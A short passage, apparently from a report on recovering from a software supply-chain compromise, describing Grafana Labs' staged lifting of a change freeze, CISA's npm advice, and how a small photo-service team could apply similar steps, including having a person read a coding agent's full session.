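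Grafana Labs froze all but critical changes on 18 May and began lifting the freeze on 26 May, one repository at a time. Each repository first had to be fully reviewed and moved to narrow, short-lived credentials. The company scanned 1,200 repositories and carried out 2,300 reviews in one critical repository alone. Mandiant, an outside firm, later found no evidence of tampering in the code delivered to users. A small team would have far less to review, but it can restart its repositories under the same conditions and leave the release job until last.

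CISA also recommends turning off npm's install scripts and waiting seven days before installing new releases. The photo service would have to leave install scripts on for the package that compiles C++ code. For the first few weeks, the team should rebuild every build, not just a sample, and start with one agent and have somebody read its full session.
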